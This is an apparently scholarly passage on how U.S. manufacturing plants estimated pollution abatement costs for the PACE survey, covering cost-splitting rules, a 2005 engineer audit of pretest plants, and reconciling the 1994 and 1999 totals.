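
All of these calculations assume that the respondent knows why the company bought the equipment. In the 2004 pretest, Gallaher and colleagues found that respondents were comfortable with the idea of incremental cost. Several had bought low-sulfur fuel, for example, and correctly reported the price difference from ordinary fuel. They had difficulty with upgrades that both reduced pollution and made production more efficient.

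One manufacturing plant had recently upgraded the spray guns it used to apply coatings. The new guns were more accurate, so they used less coating. This lowered both the plant's material costs and its emissions of volatile organic compounds, the solvent vapors that coatings give off. The plant's staff could not say which benefit had motivated the purchase, so they did not know whether to report the cost.

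Even if the plant knew the exact prices of the new spray guns and of ordinary ones, it would still not know whether the difference was an environmental cost or a sensible way to save on paint. It also could not identify a separate abatement feature, because the saving and the cleaner air both come from spraying less coating. Under any version of the survey instructions, the answer depends on why the plant bought the guns.

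That person often worked at corporate headquarters. The plant's environmental manager, who filled in the form, could see what the equipment did but had to guess why the company had approved it. Respondents in the pretest could generally identify which projects had an environmental component, but they could not tell from this alone whether the component was the reason for the project or a side benefit.

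The problem was at least twenty years old by then. The 1983 form included a question about cost offsets, and plants were supposed to leave out anything they would have recovered even without pollution rules. The U.S. Census Bureau pointed out that whoever prepared the answer therefore had to know the original motive for the decision, and it believed that this person did not always know.

Old investments were even harder to classify because some pretest plants had no records showing whether past capital projects had been environmental. Asking headquarters might have helped with recent purchases, but headquarters could not always have named a single motive. A proposal for new spray guns, for example, can list both lower material costs and lower emissions, and the people who approve it don't need to decide which one persuaded them.

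### What each rule leaves out and counts twice over

The incremental cost rule comes closest to what most users of the survey wanted. It is the only rule that gives $3 million for the hypothetical line whether the company bought it for output or for cleaner air. It mainly misses the cost of cleaner features that have become standard, because respondents then have no baseline cost to subtract. It overstates abatement spending when a respondent picks a baseline that is too cheap, or counts the whole price difference as environmental when part of it paid for lower fuel bills.

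When plants use the primary purpose rule to decide whether to report a whole project, it produces large errors in both directions. Plants leave out abatement features of projects undertaken for production, including features the law required, and they include ordinary production machinery in projects undertaken for the environment. For the invented line, the rule gives a figure that is $3 million too low or $17 million too high. The rule's advantage is that a plant with a clear project code can always produce an answer.

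The 2005 compromise avoids the largest of these errors if plants follow the general instructions rather than the new-technology example. Its weakness is that plants must be able to identify the abatement portion of a production project. This is easy for a filter added to a new line but hard for a burner redesigned to form less pollution. If two companies spent the same amount on cutting emissions, the one that had built abatement more deeply into its production would report less.

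The rules also differ in how easily a plant could manipulate them. Färe and colleagues mention a concern that respondents may have an incentive to overstate their costs. A plant that claimed the conventional line would have cost $15 million instead of $17 million would raise its figure from $3 million to $5 million. Someone with suppliers' price lists could challenge that claim, but only while the conventional model was still on the market. Under the 1992 fallback, a plant could raise its figure from zero to $20 million just by describing its motive differently, and nobody could use an invoice to disprove it.

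There is little sign that plants deliberately overstated their abatement costs. Gallaher and colleagues found no evidence of it in the pretest, and several plants had left out costs they should have reported. But those plants had volunteered and may have been more conscientious than most. A single plant also had little to gain from overstating, because its answers were confidential and were combined into a national total. An industry as a whole had more reason to want a high figure, since trade associations used the results to track what regulation cost their members. Confusion about baselines and motives is better documented than deliberate overstatement, and it could affect the figures just as much.

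Researchers disagree about whether the reported figures for prevention are too low or too high overall. Some argue that they are too low because plants leave out projects that reduce pollution but have another main purpose. Others argue that they are too high because many prevention projects also raise profits and perhaps should not count at all. Both may be right about different plants. The form did not record the baseline a plant used or its price, so nobody can recalculate the answers on a common basis.

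Färe and colleagues propose a way to estimate abatement costs without dividing the cost of equipment, such as a furnace, between production and abatement. They use data on each plant's inputs, output and emissions to estimate the most it could produce if it were free to pollute and the most it could produce under regulation. The difference between the two, multiplied by the product's price, is their estimate of the abatement cost.

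The method requires emissions data for many similar plants, which the researchers had for electric power stations. The estimates correspond to running costs rather than capital expenditure and apply to a whole plant, so they cannot show how much of the price of a particular furnace went toward cleaner air.

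## Splitting wages, energy and materials

A plant that bought a cleaner furnace had to divide the price between abatement and production only once, in the year of purchase, but it had to divide the running costs every year, usually with less information. Gallaher and colleagues found that operating costs were the hardest part of the form for the 18 pretest plants. Companies approve capital projects one at a time and often give each a code for its purpose, but they don't approve the electricity for each pump separately. The power company bills the whole site, and payroll records may not show which machine a mechanic was working on.

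None of the pretest plants had an accounting system dedicated to environmental costs. Their environmental managers said they could still identify the environmental share from the details of wages, purchases, utility bills and contracts. In earlier interviews, plant staff had said air pollution was especially difficult because air handling was integrated with normal production. Staff at several plants suggested listing control devices on the form to help them identify which equipment had running costs.

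Plants answering the 1994 survey filled in a grid, entering separate amounts for air, water and solid waste under each type of cost. Becker and Shadbegian report that the redesign team dropped the grid because it did not match the way plants kept their records. On the 2005 form, plants entered one amount for each of five types of cost and estimated what percentage of the total went to air, water and solid waste.

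| Type of cost | Reported for 2005 ($ million) | Share | Method for costs shared with production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 4,095.9 | 19.8% | Hours spent on abatement |
| Energy | 5,712.3 | 27.6% | Motor horsepower for electricity, price gap for cleaner fuel |
| Materials and supplies | 2,811.2 | 13.6% | Price gap between cleaner and ordinary materials |
| Contract work, leasing and other services | 5,209.7 | 25.2% | Invoices, divided by judgment |
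| Depreciation | 2,848.4 | 13.8% | Accounting records |

The incremental cost rule applied to operating costs too. In the guidelines' example, a production process uses $100,000 of labor and $10,000 of solvents a year. Environmental rules lead the plant to switch from oil-based to water-based solvents, which raises labor to $125,000 and solvents to $15,000. The plant reports the $30,000 increase, not the $140,000 it now spends.

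The example assumes that nothing else changed. If wages had risen by 4% in the same year, labor for the old process would have cost $104,000, and only $21,000 of the increase would be due to the new solvent. The comparison also gets harder with time, because ten years after the switch, few people at the plant will know how many hours the old solvent would take at today's output.

### Labor

For labor, EPA told plants to multiply the hours spent on abatement by pay and add benefits. These hours included work on permits, environmental audits and meetings with regulators, as well as running equipment.

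In the guidelines' example, a plant's environmental department has four people, each paid $80,000 a year. A laboratory technician earning $30 an hour spends two hours a day testing wastewater and sludge. Production workers earning $20 an hour spend ten hours a week on each of five air pollution control devices. With 35% added for benefits, the three annual costs are $432,000, $29,565 and $70,200, or about $532,000 in total. The environmental department makes up 81% of this, so the plant has to estimate hours for only the remaining 19%.

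Managers in the pretest worked in much the same way, but they often left out occasional work. One plant omitted the labor for running a wastewater treatment system and for maintenance orders on environmental equipment. Some managers did not know whether their pay figures included benefits. Gallaher and colleagues concluded that reported labor costs were probably slightly too low.

Where a plant had left out the labor for its control devices, RTI's team estimated it using an EPA rule of thumb of half an hour per device per shift. For a plant with ten devices that runs three shifts a day, 351 days a year, the calculation is:

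10 devices × 0.5 hours × 3 shifts × 351 days = 5,265 hours

5,265 hours × $30 × 1.34 = $211,653

The factor of 1.34 adds 34% for benefits. Gallaher and colleagues give 5,625 hours and $226,125 for this example, but they appear to have swapped two digits in the hours, which makes their cost about 7% too high.

EPA's rule works out to about ten hours per device per week, in line with the guidelines' example. The figure is the same for small and large devices, so it is better suited to checking a plant's answer than to replacing it.

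Counting hours also measures something slightly different from incremental cost. The 5,265 hours are the work of two or three full-time employees. If the plant hired people to do this work, their wages are an extra cost. If its existing operators fitted the work into their normal rounds, the payroll might have been the same without the devices, and the incremental cost would be close to zero. Under the instructions, the plant would report the same share of wages in both cases.

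### Energy

Few plants had separate electricity meters for their abatement equipment. The guidelines offered a way to estimate its consumption from the horsepower of the motors, which is usually in the equipment manuals. In the worked example, a plant has:

- a wastewater pump of 760 horsepower
- 25 aerators of 75 horsepower each, or 1,875 in total
- air pollution control devices, with their fans and pumps, totaling 1,475 horsepower

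The equipment totals 4,110 horsepower. One megawatt equals 1,341 horsepower, and the plant runs 8,760 hours a year, so the equipment uses 26,848 megawatt-hours a year. At $38.77 per megawatt-hour, this costs about $1,041,000. The plant also burns $641,000 of natural gas in a thermal oxidizer, a device that destroys pollutants by burning them. Its total energy cost for abatement is $1,682,000.

This calculation treats every motor as running at full power all year. If the motors averaged three-quarters of their rated power, the electricity would cost about $781,000, which is $260,000 less. Plant staff could correct for this if they knew the motors' average load, but a list of motors doesn't include that information.

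Pretest plants that estimated their electricity use typically did so with a spreadsheet of motors. Others left some of it out because estimating it all would have taken too long, especially at large sites with many meters. One plant omitted the fans and blowers in its exhaust streams and its central refrigeration units. Two electric utilities reported no electricity for abatement, an omission of about $26 million, because they did not meter what they used themselves. Under the guidelines for 2005, plants that generated their own electricity were to estimate how much went to abatement and value it at the market price.

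Energy was the largest of the five types of cost for 2005. Plants that could not measure their electricity use tended to omit it rather than guess, so the true energy cost was probably higher.

### One fan with two purposes

The horsepower method works only if each motor has a single purpose. The same fan may both clear dust and fumes for workers, which the survey excluded, and push the air through a baghouse, which the survey included.

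At a large plant, the baghouse may be hundreds of feet from the building and have its own motors. The plant can then count only the motors that pull air through the baghouse and leave out those that move air out of the building. At many smaller plants, the baghouse is attached to the building or right beside it, and one motor does both jobs. Gallaher and colleagues found that some of these plants counted all the energy used by their air-handling systems, while others counted none.

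Both answers are defensible, since the plant would run the fan for its workers anyway, but no air would reach the filters without it.

If the fan has a 100-horsepower motor that runs all year, it costs about $25,300 a year to run at the electricity price in the guidelines' example. One plant could report that amount while an identical plant reports nothing.

The incremental cost is in between. Filters resist the flow of air, so the fan needs more power than it would to clear the building alone. If clearing the building takes 60 of the fan's 100 horsepower, the filters account for the other 40, or about $10,100 a year. An engineer could estimate this share from the drop in air pressure across the filters. The guidelines didn't include this calculation and told plants to use only the number of motors and their total horsepower.

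### Cleaner fuel and materials

When a plant bought a cleaner fuel or raw material, it reported the extra cost over the ordinary one. In the guidelines' example, a plant buys 1,000 tons of low-sulfur coal at $30 a ton when it could have bought higher-sulfur coal at $20. It spends $30,000 on coal and reports $10,000 of that as an abatement cost.

This is easier than finding the baseline price of a furnace, because suppliers usually sell both grades of coal at the same time. The example assumes that a ton of either grade gives the same heat. If the plant needed 10% more of the low-sulfur coal, it would spend $33,000 instead of $20,000, an extra cost of $13,000.

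Plants counted the full cost of fuel for a thermal oxidizer installed to control air pollution, but none of the fuel for a boiler that mainly made steam and also burned off polluted air. They applied the primary purpose rule here too, so they left out any extra fuel the boiler needed to burn the polluted air.

Many supplies did not need to be split between abatement and production. Wastewater treatment chemicals, for example, are used only for abatement, and the accounts show what the plant paid for them. For this reason, pretest respondents found materials fairly easy to report, although several said they might have missed small purchases that were not worth tracing.

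Where plants had left out the cost of supplies for their air pollution control devices, RTI's team usually followed an EPA cost manual and assumed that supplies cost as much as the labor to maintain the devices. Any error in the estimated maintenance hours would therefore also affect the materials estimate.

### Contract work

Plants could readily see from invoices what they had paid contractors. Most of this money went to managing solid waste, such as handling sludge and running landfills. The category also included laboratory tests, leased abatement equipment and fees paid to a local government for treating industrial wastewater. If a plant hired a consultant to test its emissions, it reported the consultant's fee under contract work and the time of employees who helped under labor.

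Invoices were hard to split when they covered several kinds of work. If a maintenance contractor serviced both production machinery and scrubbers, the environmental manager had to judge how much of the bill to include. Some smaller plants had a single contract for all their waste, including office and cafeteria trash, and could report the whole bill.

Errors in contract work therefore probably made the figures too high, while omitted electricity made them too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out at a particular plant, since a small factory with one waste contract may overstate its costs and a large one with dozens of unmetered fans may understate them.

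### Cost offsets

Plants entered cost offsets, such as the value of recovered materials, separately instead of deducting them from their operating costs.

In one of the guidelines' examples, a manufacturer installs a closed-cycle water recovery system to avoid dumping chemicals into the water. The system captures the chemicals and returns them to production, so the manufacturer buys fewer new ones. On the form, the manufacturer reports the abatement portion of the equipment's price as capital expenditure, the cost of running the system as operating costs, and the value of the recovered chemicals as a cost offset.

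Suppose the system costs $200,000 a year, including depreciation, and recovers chemicals worth $150,000. The plant reports a gross operating cost of $200,000 and an offset of $150,000, so its net cost is $50,000 a year. Using the gross operating cost alone would overstate the plant's burden by a factor of four.

For 2005, manufacturers reported $2,187.9 million in cost offsets. Subtracting these from operating costs of $20,677.6 million leaves a net cost of $18,489.7 million, about 11% less. The percentage was much larger in some industries. Makers of fabricated metal products reported offsets equal to 43% of their operating costs, and machine shops reported most of these, $250.0 million. Machine shops produce a lot of scrap metal, which many would sell whether or not they cared about pollution. Some of their offsets may therefore not have belonged on the form, but the published figures do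 not show what the shops recovered.

Plants tracked large offsets better than small ones. Plants that recovered expensive metals such as cobalt and platinum had special accounts for them, but the value of crushed drums, compacted cardboard or solvents that went straight back into production was harder to track.

One pretest plant reported that selling its sludge had extended the life of its landfill from 25 to 50 years and cut the estimated cost of closing it from $800,000 to $200,000 a year. If the plant's operating costs already included the lower figure, entering the $600,000 saving as an offset would count it twice.

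The 1999 form had no question about cost offsets, as Becker and Shadbegian point out, so net costs are not available for that year.

### Depreciation

Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years the plant uses it. If a plant writes off a $10 million scrubber in equal amounts over 20 years, it reports $10 million of capital expenditure in the first year and $500,000 of depreciation in each of the 20 years.

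The 2005 totals can answer two different questions, depending on how a user treats depreciation:

| Measure | Calculation ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending during the year | 5,907.8 capital + 17,829.2 operating costs without depreciation | 23,737.0 |
| Yearly cost of running and wearing out equipment | Operating costs with depreciation | 20,677.6 |
| Both totals added together | 5,907.8 + 20,677.6 | 26,585.4 |

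The last figure overstates spending during the year by 12% because it includes depreciation. The second figure is closer to the annual cost of abatement, but it leaves out the return the company could have earned by investing its money elsewhere.

Plants reported the depreciation in their accounts, which can differ from the equipment's actual loss of value. For example, a scrubber that the plant has fully written off adds no depreciation, even if it runs for another ten years. Gallaher and colleagues explain that the expert panel advising on the redesign would have preferred the actual loss but thought it too difficult for plants to determine.

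Depreciation also depends on the accounting method. Under double declining balance, a common method that charges more in the early years, first-year depreciation on the $10 million scrubber would be $1 million instead of $500,000. The pretest form had a question about the method, but the 2005 form did not, so users of the data cannot adjust for the difference.

The 2005 guidelines also confusingly told plants to report "year-end accumulated depreciation", which in accounting normally means the total since purchase, but went on to describe depreciation charged during the year. For a ten-year-old scrubber that depreciates by $500,000 a year, the first reading gives $5 million and the second $500,000. Few plants can have reported the accumulated figure, because the depreciation reported across all plants for 2005 was less than half of that year's capital expenditure, and decades of accumulated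 depreciation would have come to far more.

Depreciation was fairly easy to find for large, separate systems such as wastewater treatment, which plants often ran as their own business unit. For a process change, the plant had to apply the split it had made when it bought the equipment. If $6 million of the $40 million furnace was for cleaner air, a plant writing it off over 20 years should report $300,000 of depreciation a year. But its accounts would probably list a single furnace with a yearly charge of $2 million. Unless someone had kept a record of the $6 million, a later manager would have to estimate the baseline again, years after the purchase.

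## Checking plants' answers against engineers' estimates

For more than thirty years, nobody compared plants' answers to the PACE survey with an outside estimate of what their pollution control should have cost. The Census Bureau could catch figures that were plainly impossible. Ross and colleagues cite a review of past surveys in which 6% of the plants that had invested in abatement reported more abatement capital than total capital spending. Some of these contradictions may have come from errors in the totals, which were taken from another survey. But comparing abatement capital with total capital spending would not catch a plant that reported a scrubber at twice its price, as long as the plant's total was higher than the reported figure.

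Experts wanted a stronger check but doubted it was feasible. In March 2000 the research institute Resources for the Future held a workshop on the survey, and *Workshop Report* (Burtraw, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) gives the participants' ratings of each proposal. Of the 27 people who rated audits of plants' answers, 21 thought them important, but only seven of those 21 also thought them feasible. Eighteen people thought case studies of how plants divided capital costs between environmental and other purposes were important, but only five of those 18 thought them feasible.

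EPA carried out a small audit of this kind in 2005, as part of the pretest of the redesigned form.

### How the engineers built their estimates

EPA asked large and medium-sized plants in heavily polluting industries to volunteer. The 18 plants recruited were four paper mills, three iron and steel plants, two chemical plants, two electric utilities, two metal fabricators, an oil refinery, and one maker each of computers, electronic equipment, furniture and plastics. They had between 115 and 2,700 employees. In the summer of 2005, each plant had four weeks to fill in the form for its 2004 spending. An engineer and an economist from RTI International then visited, went through the answers with the staff and toured the plant to see what abatement equipment it ran. From this, RTI estimated what the equipment and its operation should have cost.

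For capital expenditure, the engineers looked up the price of similar equipment in EPA publications, trade association documents, construction cost guides and suppliers' websites, then adjusted it for the site and converted it to 2004 prices. They had to judge which equipment was similar. For electrostatic precipitators at paper mills, RTI used the industry's 2003 prices for oversized models that can keep running during maintenance, rather than EPA's 1991 prices for standard models, because the industry's prices were newer and closer to what the mills had installed.

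For operating costs, the engineers multiplied the number of environmental staff by published average pay. They estimated fuel and electricity from the equipment's specifications, and they compared what plants paid for chemicals and landfill with published prices.

These estimates were only partly independent, because the staff numbers and specifications came from the plants. When a project ran over several years, RTI priced the whole project and asked the plant what share of the cost belonged to 2004. If a plant wrongly assigned half of a $100 million project to that year instead of a third, its own figure and the engineers' would both be about $50 million, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

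RTI could price 74% of the costs that plants had reported. The largest part of the rest was materials and contract work, because the plants' accounts showed what they had paid but gave few details. RTI thought these figures were probably accurate because they came straight from the accounts. That is reasonable for the amounts paid, but it is less certain that the work was environmental, since managers often used their own judgment to decide this for maintenance contracts.

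### A close match on capital expenditure

Gallaher and colleagues' comparison covers 95% of the capital expenditure plants reported. The last column shows the plants' figure as a percentage of the engineers' estimate, counting only spending the engineers could price.

| Activity | Reported ($ thousand) | Part the engineers could price ($ thousand) | Engineers' estimate ($ thousand) | Plants' figure as % of engineers' |
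|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 158,954 | 156,493 | 160,667 | 97.4% |
| Recycling | 26 | None | None | – |
| Disposal | 3,261 | 274 | 194 | 141.2% |
| Prevention | 3,016 | 151 | 120 | 125.8% |
| Total | 165,256 | 156,927 | 160,997 | 97.5% |

(The published parts of the two middle columns fall slightly short of the published totals.)

The plants' total was within 3% of the engineers' estimate, which looks like strong support for the survey. Individual plants were also close, with figures ranging from 89% to 114% of the engineers' at the eight plants where RTI could make the comparison. The other ten had either no capital spending to check or none that RTI could price.

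However, the total depends on very few projects. The two electric utilities accounted for 72% of the capital expenditure, nearly all of it for treatment. Both were installing selective catalytic reduction systems, which use a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides from boiler exhaust. Based on the published averages, the utilities and the plastics factory together accounted for about 94%.

Without the utilities, the plants' figure rises from 97.5% to 111.1% of the engineers'. The utilities reported about $8 million (6%) less than the engineers expected, and the manufacturers about $4 million (11%) more. The manufacturers' figure is more relevant because the 2005 survey left out electric utilities. A difference of 11% is still a good match for equipment of this kind.

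### Almost no check on process changes

The match between plants' answers and engineers' estimates is almost no evidence about process changes. Plants in the pretest reported $3.0 million of capital expenditure on prevention, or 1.8% of their total, and the engineers could price only $151,000 of it. In the full survey for 2005, prevention's share was 36%.

That is about a tenth of 1% of all the capital they checked, so even a very large error in it would barely have changed the total. If the plants had reported ten times as much for those projects, the overall figure would have moved from 97.5% to 98.3%.

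The $151,000 may not include any redesigned processes. According to Gallaher and colleagues, the pretest plants' prevention projects typically aimed to prevent and contain spills. A containment wall around a tank has its own price and no role in production, so its cost is as easy to estimate as a scrubber's.

Spending on a cleaner furnace would have been much harder to check. An engineer with a cost guide could confirm that the furnace cost about $40 million, but not that $6 million of this went toward cleaner air. To check that, the engineer would need to know what the plant would have spent if it hadn't been trying to reduce pollution. The engineer couldn't learn this by touring the plant, and asking the manager would mean repeating the plant's own figure instead of testing it.

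Ross and colleagues had suggested a cheaper check that could cover every plant in the survey. Plants would report how many control techniques they had installed, and EPA or researchers would multiply these numbers by standard costs to test the reported spending or fill in missing answers. Ross and colleagues hoped this would help with prevention in particular. But the 2005 form had only tick boxes for prevention, not counts, so the method can flag an implausible figure for baghouses but not for a redesigned process.

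### Operating costs and the missing electricity

The engineers could price only 48% of operating costs, and the results were much further apart.

| Type of cost | Reported ($ thousand) | Part the engineers could price ($ thousand) | Engineers' estimate ($ thousand) | Plants' figure as % of engineers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 23,137 | 17,681 | 12,785 | 138.3% |
| Energy | 28,716 | 16,698 | 41,689 | 40.1% |
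| Materials and supplies | 19,171 | 6,712 | 2,945 | 227.9% |
| Contract work and leasing | 23,882 | 4,757 | 3,110 | 153.0% |
| Total | 94,905 | 45,848 | 60,529 | 75.7% |

Plants as a group left out about a quarter of their operating costs, all of it unmetered electricity at the two utilities. Abatement equipment, mainly for removing sulfur from exhaust gas, used between 1% and 5% of the electricity they generated. RTI estimated the missing cost at between $5 million and $20 million per utility, or about $26 million in all. The two had reported combined operating costs of $13.3 million, so including the electricity would have roughly tripled their figure.

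Without the two utilities, the remaining 16 plants' figure was 134% of the engineers', so an apparent understatement of 24% became an apparent overstatement of 34%. Neither percentage is a sound estimate of the error in the national survey, and Gallaher and colleagues caution that the sample is too small for statistical conclusions.

The utilities' omission also obscures how accurately the other plants estimated their energy spending. The plants' energy figure is about 106% of the engineers' estimate once the missing $26 million is subtracted from that estimate. This is surprisingly close, given how many managers said they had left out fans or other equipment without separate meters.

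Wages are more puzzling, because the interviews had suggested that plants slightly understated them, yet the plants' figure was 38% above the engineers'. Oversized equipment is unlikely to be the main reason, since RTI started from the plants' own staff numbers and added hours it thought were missing. The plants may have paid more than the published averages, or their totals may have included people who were not on the staff lists they gave RTI, but the published results don't show which.

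### Why the engineers expected to come out low

Gallaher and colleagues expected RTI's estimates to be lower than the true costs, for two reasons. First, plants often buy more abatement capacity than they need. A plant that produces a million gallons of wastewater a day may install a system for 1.3 million, to cope with surges, leave room for expansion or stay well below its legal limit. An engineer working from standard manuals would price a system for a million gallons and the energy and chemicals to run it. Second, long pipe runs and cramped buildings at real sites add costs that the manuals don't include.

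By this reasoning, a plant that answers accurately should report somewhat more than the engineers' estimate, so the manufacturers' 111% for capital is about what one would expect. Oversized equipment may also explain part of the 134% for operating costs. But nobody measured how oversized the equipment was, so we can't tell whether an accurate plant would have reported 105% or 140% of the engineers' estimate. This makes the check a weak test for overstatement, because inflated answers and oversized treatment systems would both raise the reported figure above the estimate.

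At least one of RTI's choices would have the opposite effect. Plants often said they paid less for electricity than their state's published industrial rate, because large customers can negotiate discounts. RTI could not verify the plants' rates, so it used the published ones, which would make its energy estimates too high.

The engineers' figures were also uncertain. When EPA estimates the cost of a proposed regulation, it claims an accuracy of no better than plus or minus 30%, and the uncertainty can reach 50% where it lacks information about individual sites. If engineers estimate a cost of $1 million and a plant reports $1.3 million, a 30% margin means the plant could be right, or could have reported nearly twice a true cost of $700,000.

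### Large errors at single plants

Even by the 30% standard, fewer than half of the plants matched the engineers on operating costs.

| Plants' operating costs as % of engineers' estimate | Number of plants | Which plants |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 4 | Both utilities (0% and 2%), the refinery (19%), a metal fabricator (56%) |
| 70% to 130% | 8 | Three paper mills, both chemical plants, the other metal fabricator, the furniture maker, the plastics factory |
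| Above 130% | 6 | All three steel plants (136%, 154% and 163%), the computer maker (141%), the electronic equipment maker (201%), a pulp mill (295%) |

Widening the range to 50% brings in only three more plants. Some of the extreme figures rest on little evidence. For example, RTI could price only 3.5% of the refinery's operating costs. Others are harder to dismiss, such as the pulp mill's, which was almost three times the engineers' figure even though RTI priced all of the mill's operating costs.

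The median plant, however, reported 99% of the engineers' estimate. High and low answers largely offset each other, so a total can look accurate even when most of the answers in it are not. For example, the computer maker reported 141% of the engineers' estimate and the metal fabricator reported 56%. If the estimate had been $1 million for each, the two plants would have reported $1.41 million and $0.56 million. Their combined $1.97 million is within 2% of the engineers' $2 million.

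Gallaher and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies mostly offset each other and do not seriously bias the totals, but that researchers who use individual plants' answers should be cautious. For example, if the electronic equipment maker and the metal fabricator at 56% had the same true costs, and the engineers were right about both, one plant would appear to spend 3.6 times as much as the other. Any difference in their productivity or employment would then seem related to environmental spending.

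It is less certain that the totals are right, because errors cancel only if some plants report too much and others too little. Both utilities left out the same cost for the same reason, and adding more utilities to the sample would not have helped. All three steel plants reported well above the engineers' estimates, while three of the four paper mills reported between 72% and 86% of them. With so few plants, this difference between industries could be chance. If it isn't, the survey's figures for whole industries could be wrong even when the national total is about right.

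### Deliberate overstatement

The interviews gave no sign that plants were inflating their costs, but the comparison with the engineers' estimates is more ambiguous. Nine of the 16 plants other than the utilities reported higher operating costs than RTI estimated, which could mean that the plants' answers were inflated or that RTI's estimates were low. The figures for cost offsets (savings and income from abatement) suggest that plants did not inflate their costs. Where RTI could estimate these offsets, plants had reported $1,965,000, almost 16 times RTI's $124,000. A manager who wanted pollution control to look expensive would have played them down. However, RTI could estimate only 14% of the offsets that plants reported.

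All of this evidence comes from volunteers, and a company that was inflating its figures would have had good reason to decline a visit from an engineer. The volunteers also had less to gain from a high figure than plants in the real survey, since their answers would not enter any published national total. On the other hand, two or three EPA employees could read the pretest answers, so a manager with a grievance about regulation could reach the agency more directly than usual. The pretest makes widespread, blatant inflation less likely, but it cannot rule out a modest upward bias among the thousands of plants that did not volunteer.

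Becker and Shadbegian suspected dishonesty in the opposite direction from some of the plants that reported no operating costs in the larger pilot survey. The pretest form shows a clear motive, since it took an estimated ten hours to complete, and a manager who ticked the box for zero spending could skip almost everything except the signature.

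## Comparing totals across years when the questionnaire changes

Many of the errors that RTI's engineers found would not distort trends if plants made the same errors every year. If every plant had overstated its costs by 10% in both 1994 and 1999, the percentage change between the two years would still be right. This holds only if the questions stay the same, and EPA rewrote most of them for 1999.

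Most of the drop in manufacturers' reported pollution abatement operating costs between 1994 and 1999 comes from the change in the questionnaire. The Census Bureau published manufacturing operating costs of $20.7 billion for 1994 and $10.2 billion for 1999, about half as much. The top line of the 1999 summary table is $11.9 billion, but that total includes industries outside manufacturing.

### What changed in 1999

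The 1994 operating costs covered treatment, prevention, recycling and disposal, along with monitoring and paperwork. On EPA's 1999 form, "pollution abatement" meant treatment alone. The instruction booklet gave two definitions of the term on the same page. The first included prevention, recycling and disposal, while the second, which the form used, covered only the removal of pollutants "after their creation". A respondent who read only the first could have entered all of a plant's costs under abatement and then entered some of them again later in the form.

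Other changes also affected the totals:

- Prevention had its own item, with a single amount for capital expenditure and operating costs together.
- Monitoring and administration moved toward the back of the form, again with capital and operating costs merged.
- Depreciation disappeared. In 1994 it had come to almost $3.0 billion, more than 15% of operating costs.
- "All industries" in the published tables now included mines and electric utilities. In 1994 it had meant manufacturing only.

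Beside the amounts, plants found a new box to tick if the information was not available or they had not collected it.

When EPA announced the results, it gave operating costs of $16.8 billion because it added disposal and recycling to treatment. That made three official figures for 1999: $10.2 billion, $11.9 billion and $16.8 billion. Each was correct for its own definition, but none was comparable with the 1994 figure.

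### Putting both years on the same basis

Becker and Shadbegian rebuilt the totals for the two years from their parts, using plants' confidential answers where the published tables lacked detail. The total for end-of-pipe capital was fairly simple to rebuild. They added treatment and disposal capital for 1999, then removed small plants and any industries that only one of the surveys had covered.

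The 1999 prevention figure combined capital and operating costs, and nobody could separate them, so Becker and Shadbegian added process-change capital to the operating costs for 1994. The 1999 items for monitoring and administration also included work on underground storage tanks and contaminated sites, so they had to add all spending on tanks and cleanup to both years. The table groups their steps.

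| Step | 1994 ($ million) | 1999 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Published operating costs for air, water and solid waste | 18,772.0 | 10,073.7 |
| Add disposal and recycling | Already included | 4,434.4 |
| Add prevention (for 1994, process-change capital) | 3,130.1 | 2,101.9 |
| Add monitoring and administration | Already included | 1,667.0 |
| Add permits | Already included | 707.0 |
| Add storage tanks, site cleanup and pollution of more than one kind | 1,982.8 | 1,243.4 |
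| Subtract depreciation | −3,054.5 | Not collected |
| Subtract small plants and industries covered in only one year | −76.2 | −684.2 |
| Add end-of-pipe capital | 4,444.4 | 4,269.4 |
| Comparable total | 25,198.6 | 23,812.6 |
| Per $1,000 of value added | $17.92 | $13.07 |

On this basis, spending fell by only 5.5% in dollars, or about 13% after inflation. Manufacturers' value added, which is roughly the value of what they made minus the cost of the materials and energy they bought, grew by 29.6% over the same period, so pollution control spending fell by 27% relative to value added. Much of that fall came from growth in output that spending did not match.

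The 1994 and 1999 totals are still not fully comparable. The 1999 figure for permits includes some fees and charges that plants had to leave out in 1994, which makes the 1999 total slightly too high. Removing them would make the fall between the two years larger.

### Refineries, steel mills and prevention

Becker and Shadbegian repeated the calculation for a few heavily polluting industries whose boundaries had hardly changed.

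| Industry | 1994, per $1,000 of value added | 1999, per $1,000 of value added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum refineries | $218.24 | $86.79 | −60% |
| Plastic materials and resins | $55.48 | $46.70 | −16% |
| Steel mills | $57.53 | $64.00 | +11% |

The Census Bureau withheld some figures for pulp mills to protect confidentiality, so the change there can only be estimated as between a 3% fall and a 20% rise. The best estimate is 8.5% growth.

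At least part of the fall at refineries may be real, because the earlier spending included a building program that would eventually end. In its report for 1994, the Census Bureau warned that the petroleum industry's capital expenditure included equipment for making the cleaner fuel required by the Clean Air Act. Plants generally could not separate this spending from spending on their own pollution control. The industry's abatement capital expenditure had risen from $917 million in 1990 to $2,572 million in 1994.

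It cannot explain the whole decline, however. If the petroleum industry had spent only its 1990 amount in 1994, the comparable total for all manufacturers would have been about $1.66 billion lower. Manufacturers' spending per $1,000 of value added would still have fallen by 22%, from $16.74 to $13.07.

The result for prevention is the strangest. The 1999 form did not separate out prevention capital, so Becker and Shadbegian could only calculate an upper limit. They assumed that all $2,101.9 million of prevention spending and all $507.6 million of monitoring spending was capital. Adding $120.1 million of recycling capital gives $2,729.6 million, or $1.50 per $1,000 of value added, compared with $2.23 for the same activities in 1994. Prevention capital had therefore fallen by at least 33% relative to value added, even on assumptions they call "ridiculously generous".

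The researchers expected growth, since prevention, recycling and monitoring had surely become more common. They suggest that companies may have made these changes mainly for efficiency, in which case plants were right to leave them out.

### Did spending fall, or only the reported figures?

Sampling error is too small to explain the overall result. The relative standard error measures how much a total could vary because of chance in choosing the sample. For 1999, the Census Bureau put it at 2% for manufacturers' operating costs and 6% for their capital expenditure.

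A real decline is possible, because manufacturing could have shifted toward cleaner industries or finished installing the equipment that new rules required. Becker and Shadbegian doubt that these changes account for most of the fall. Capital expenditure can drop quickly once a project is complete, but the equipment still needs power, chemicals and staff. Yet by their most cautious estimate, operating costs also fell by at least 14% relative to value added. They considered whether the earlier figures had been too high, but other research on PACE data suggested they were too low.

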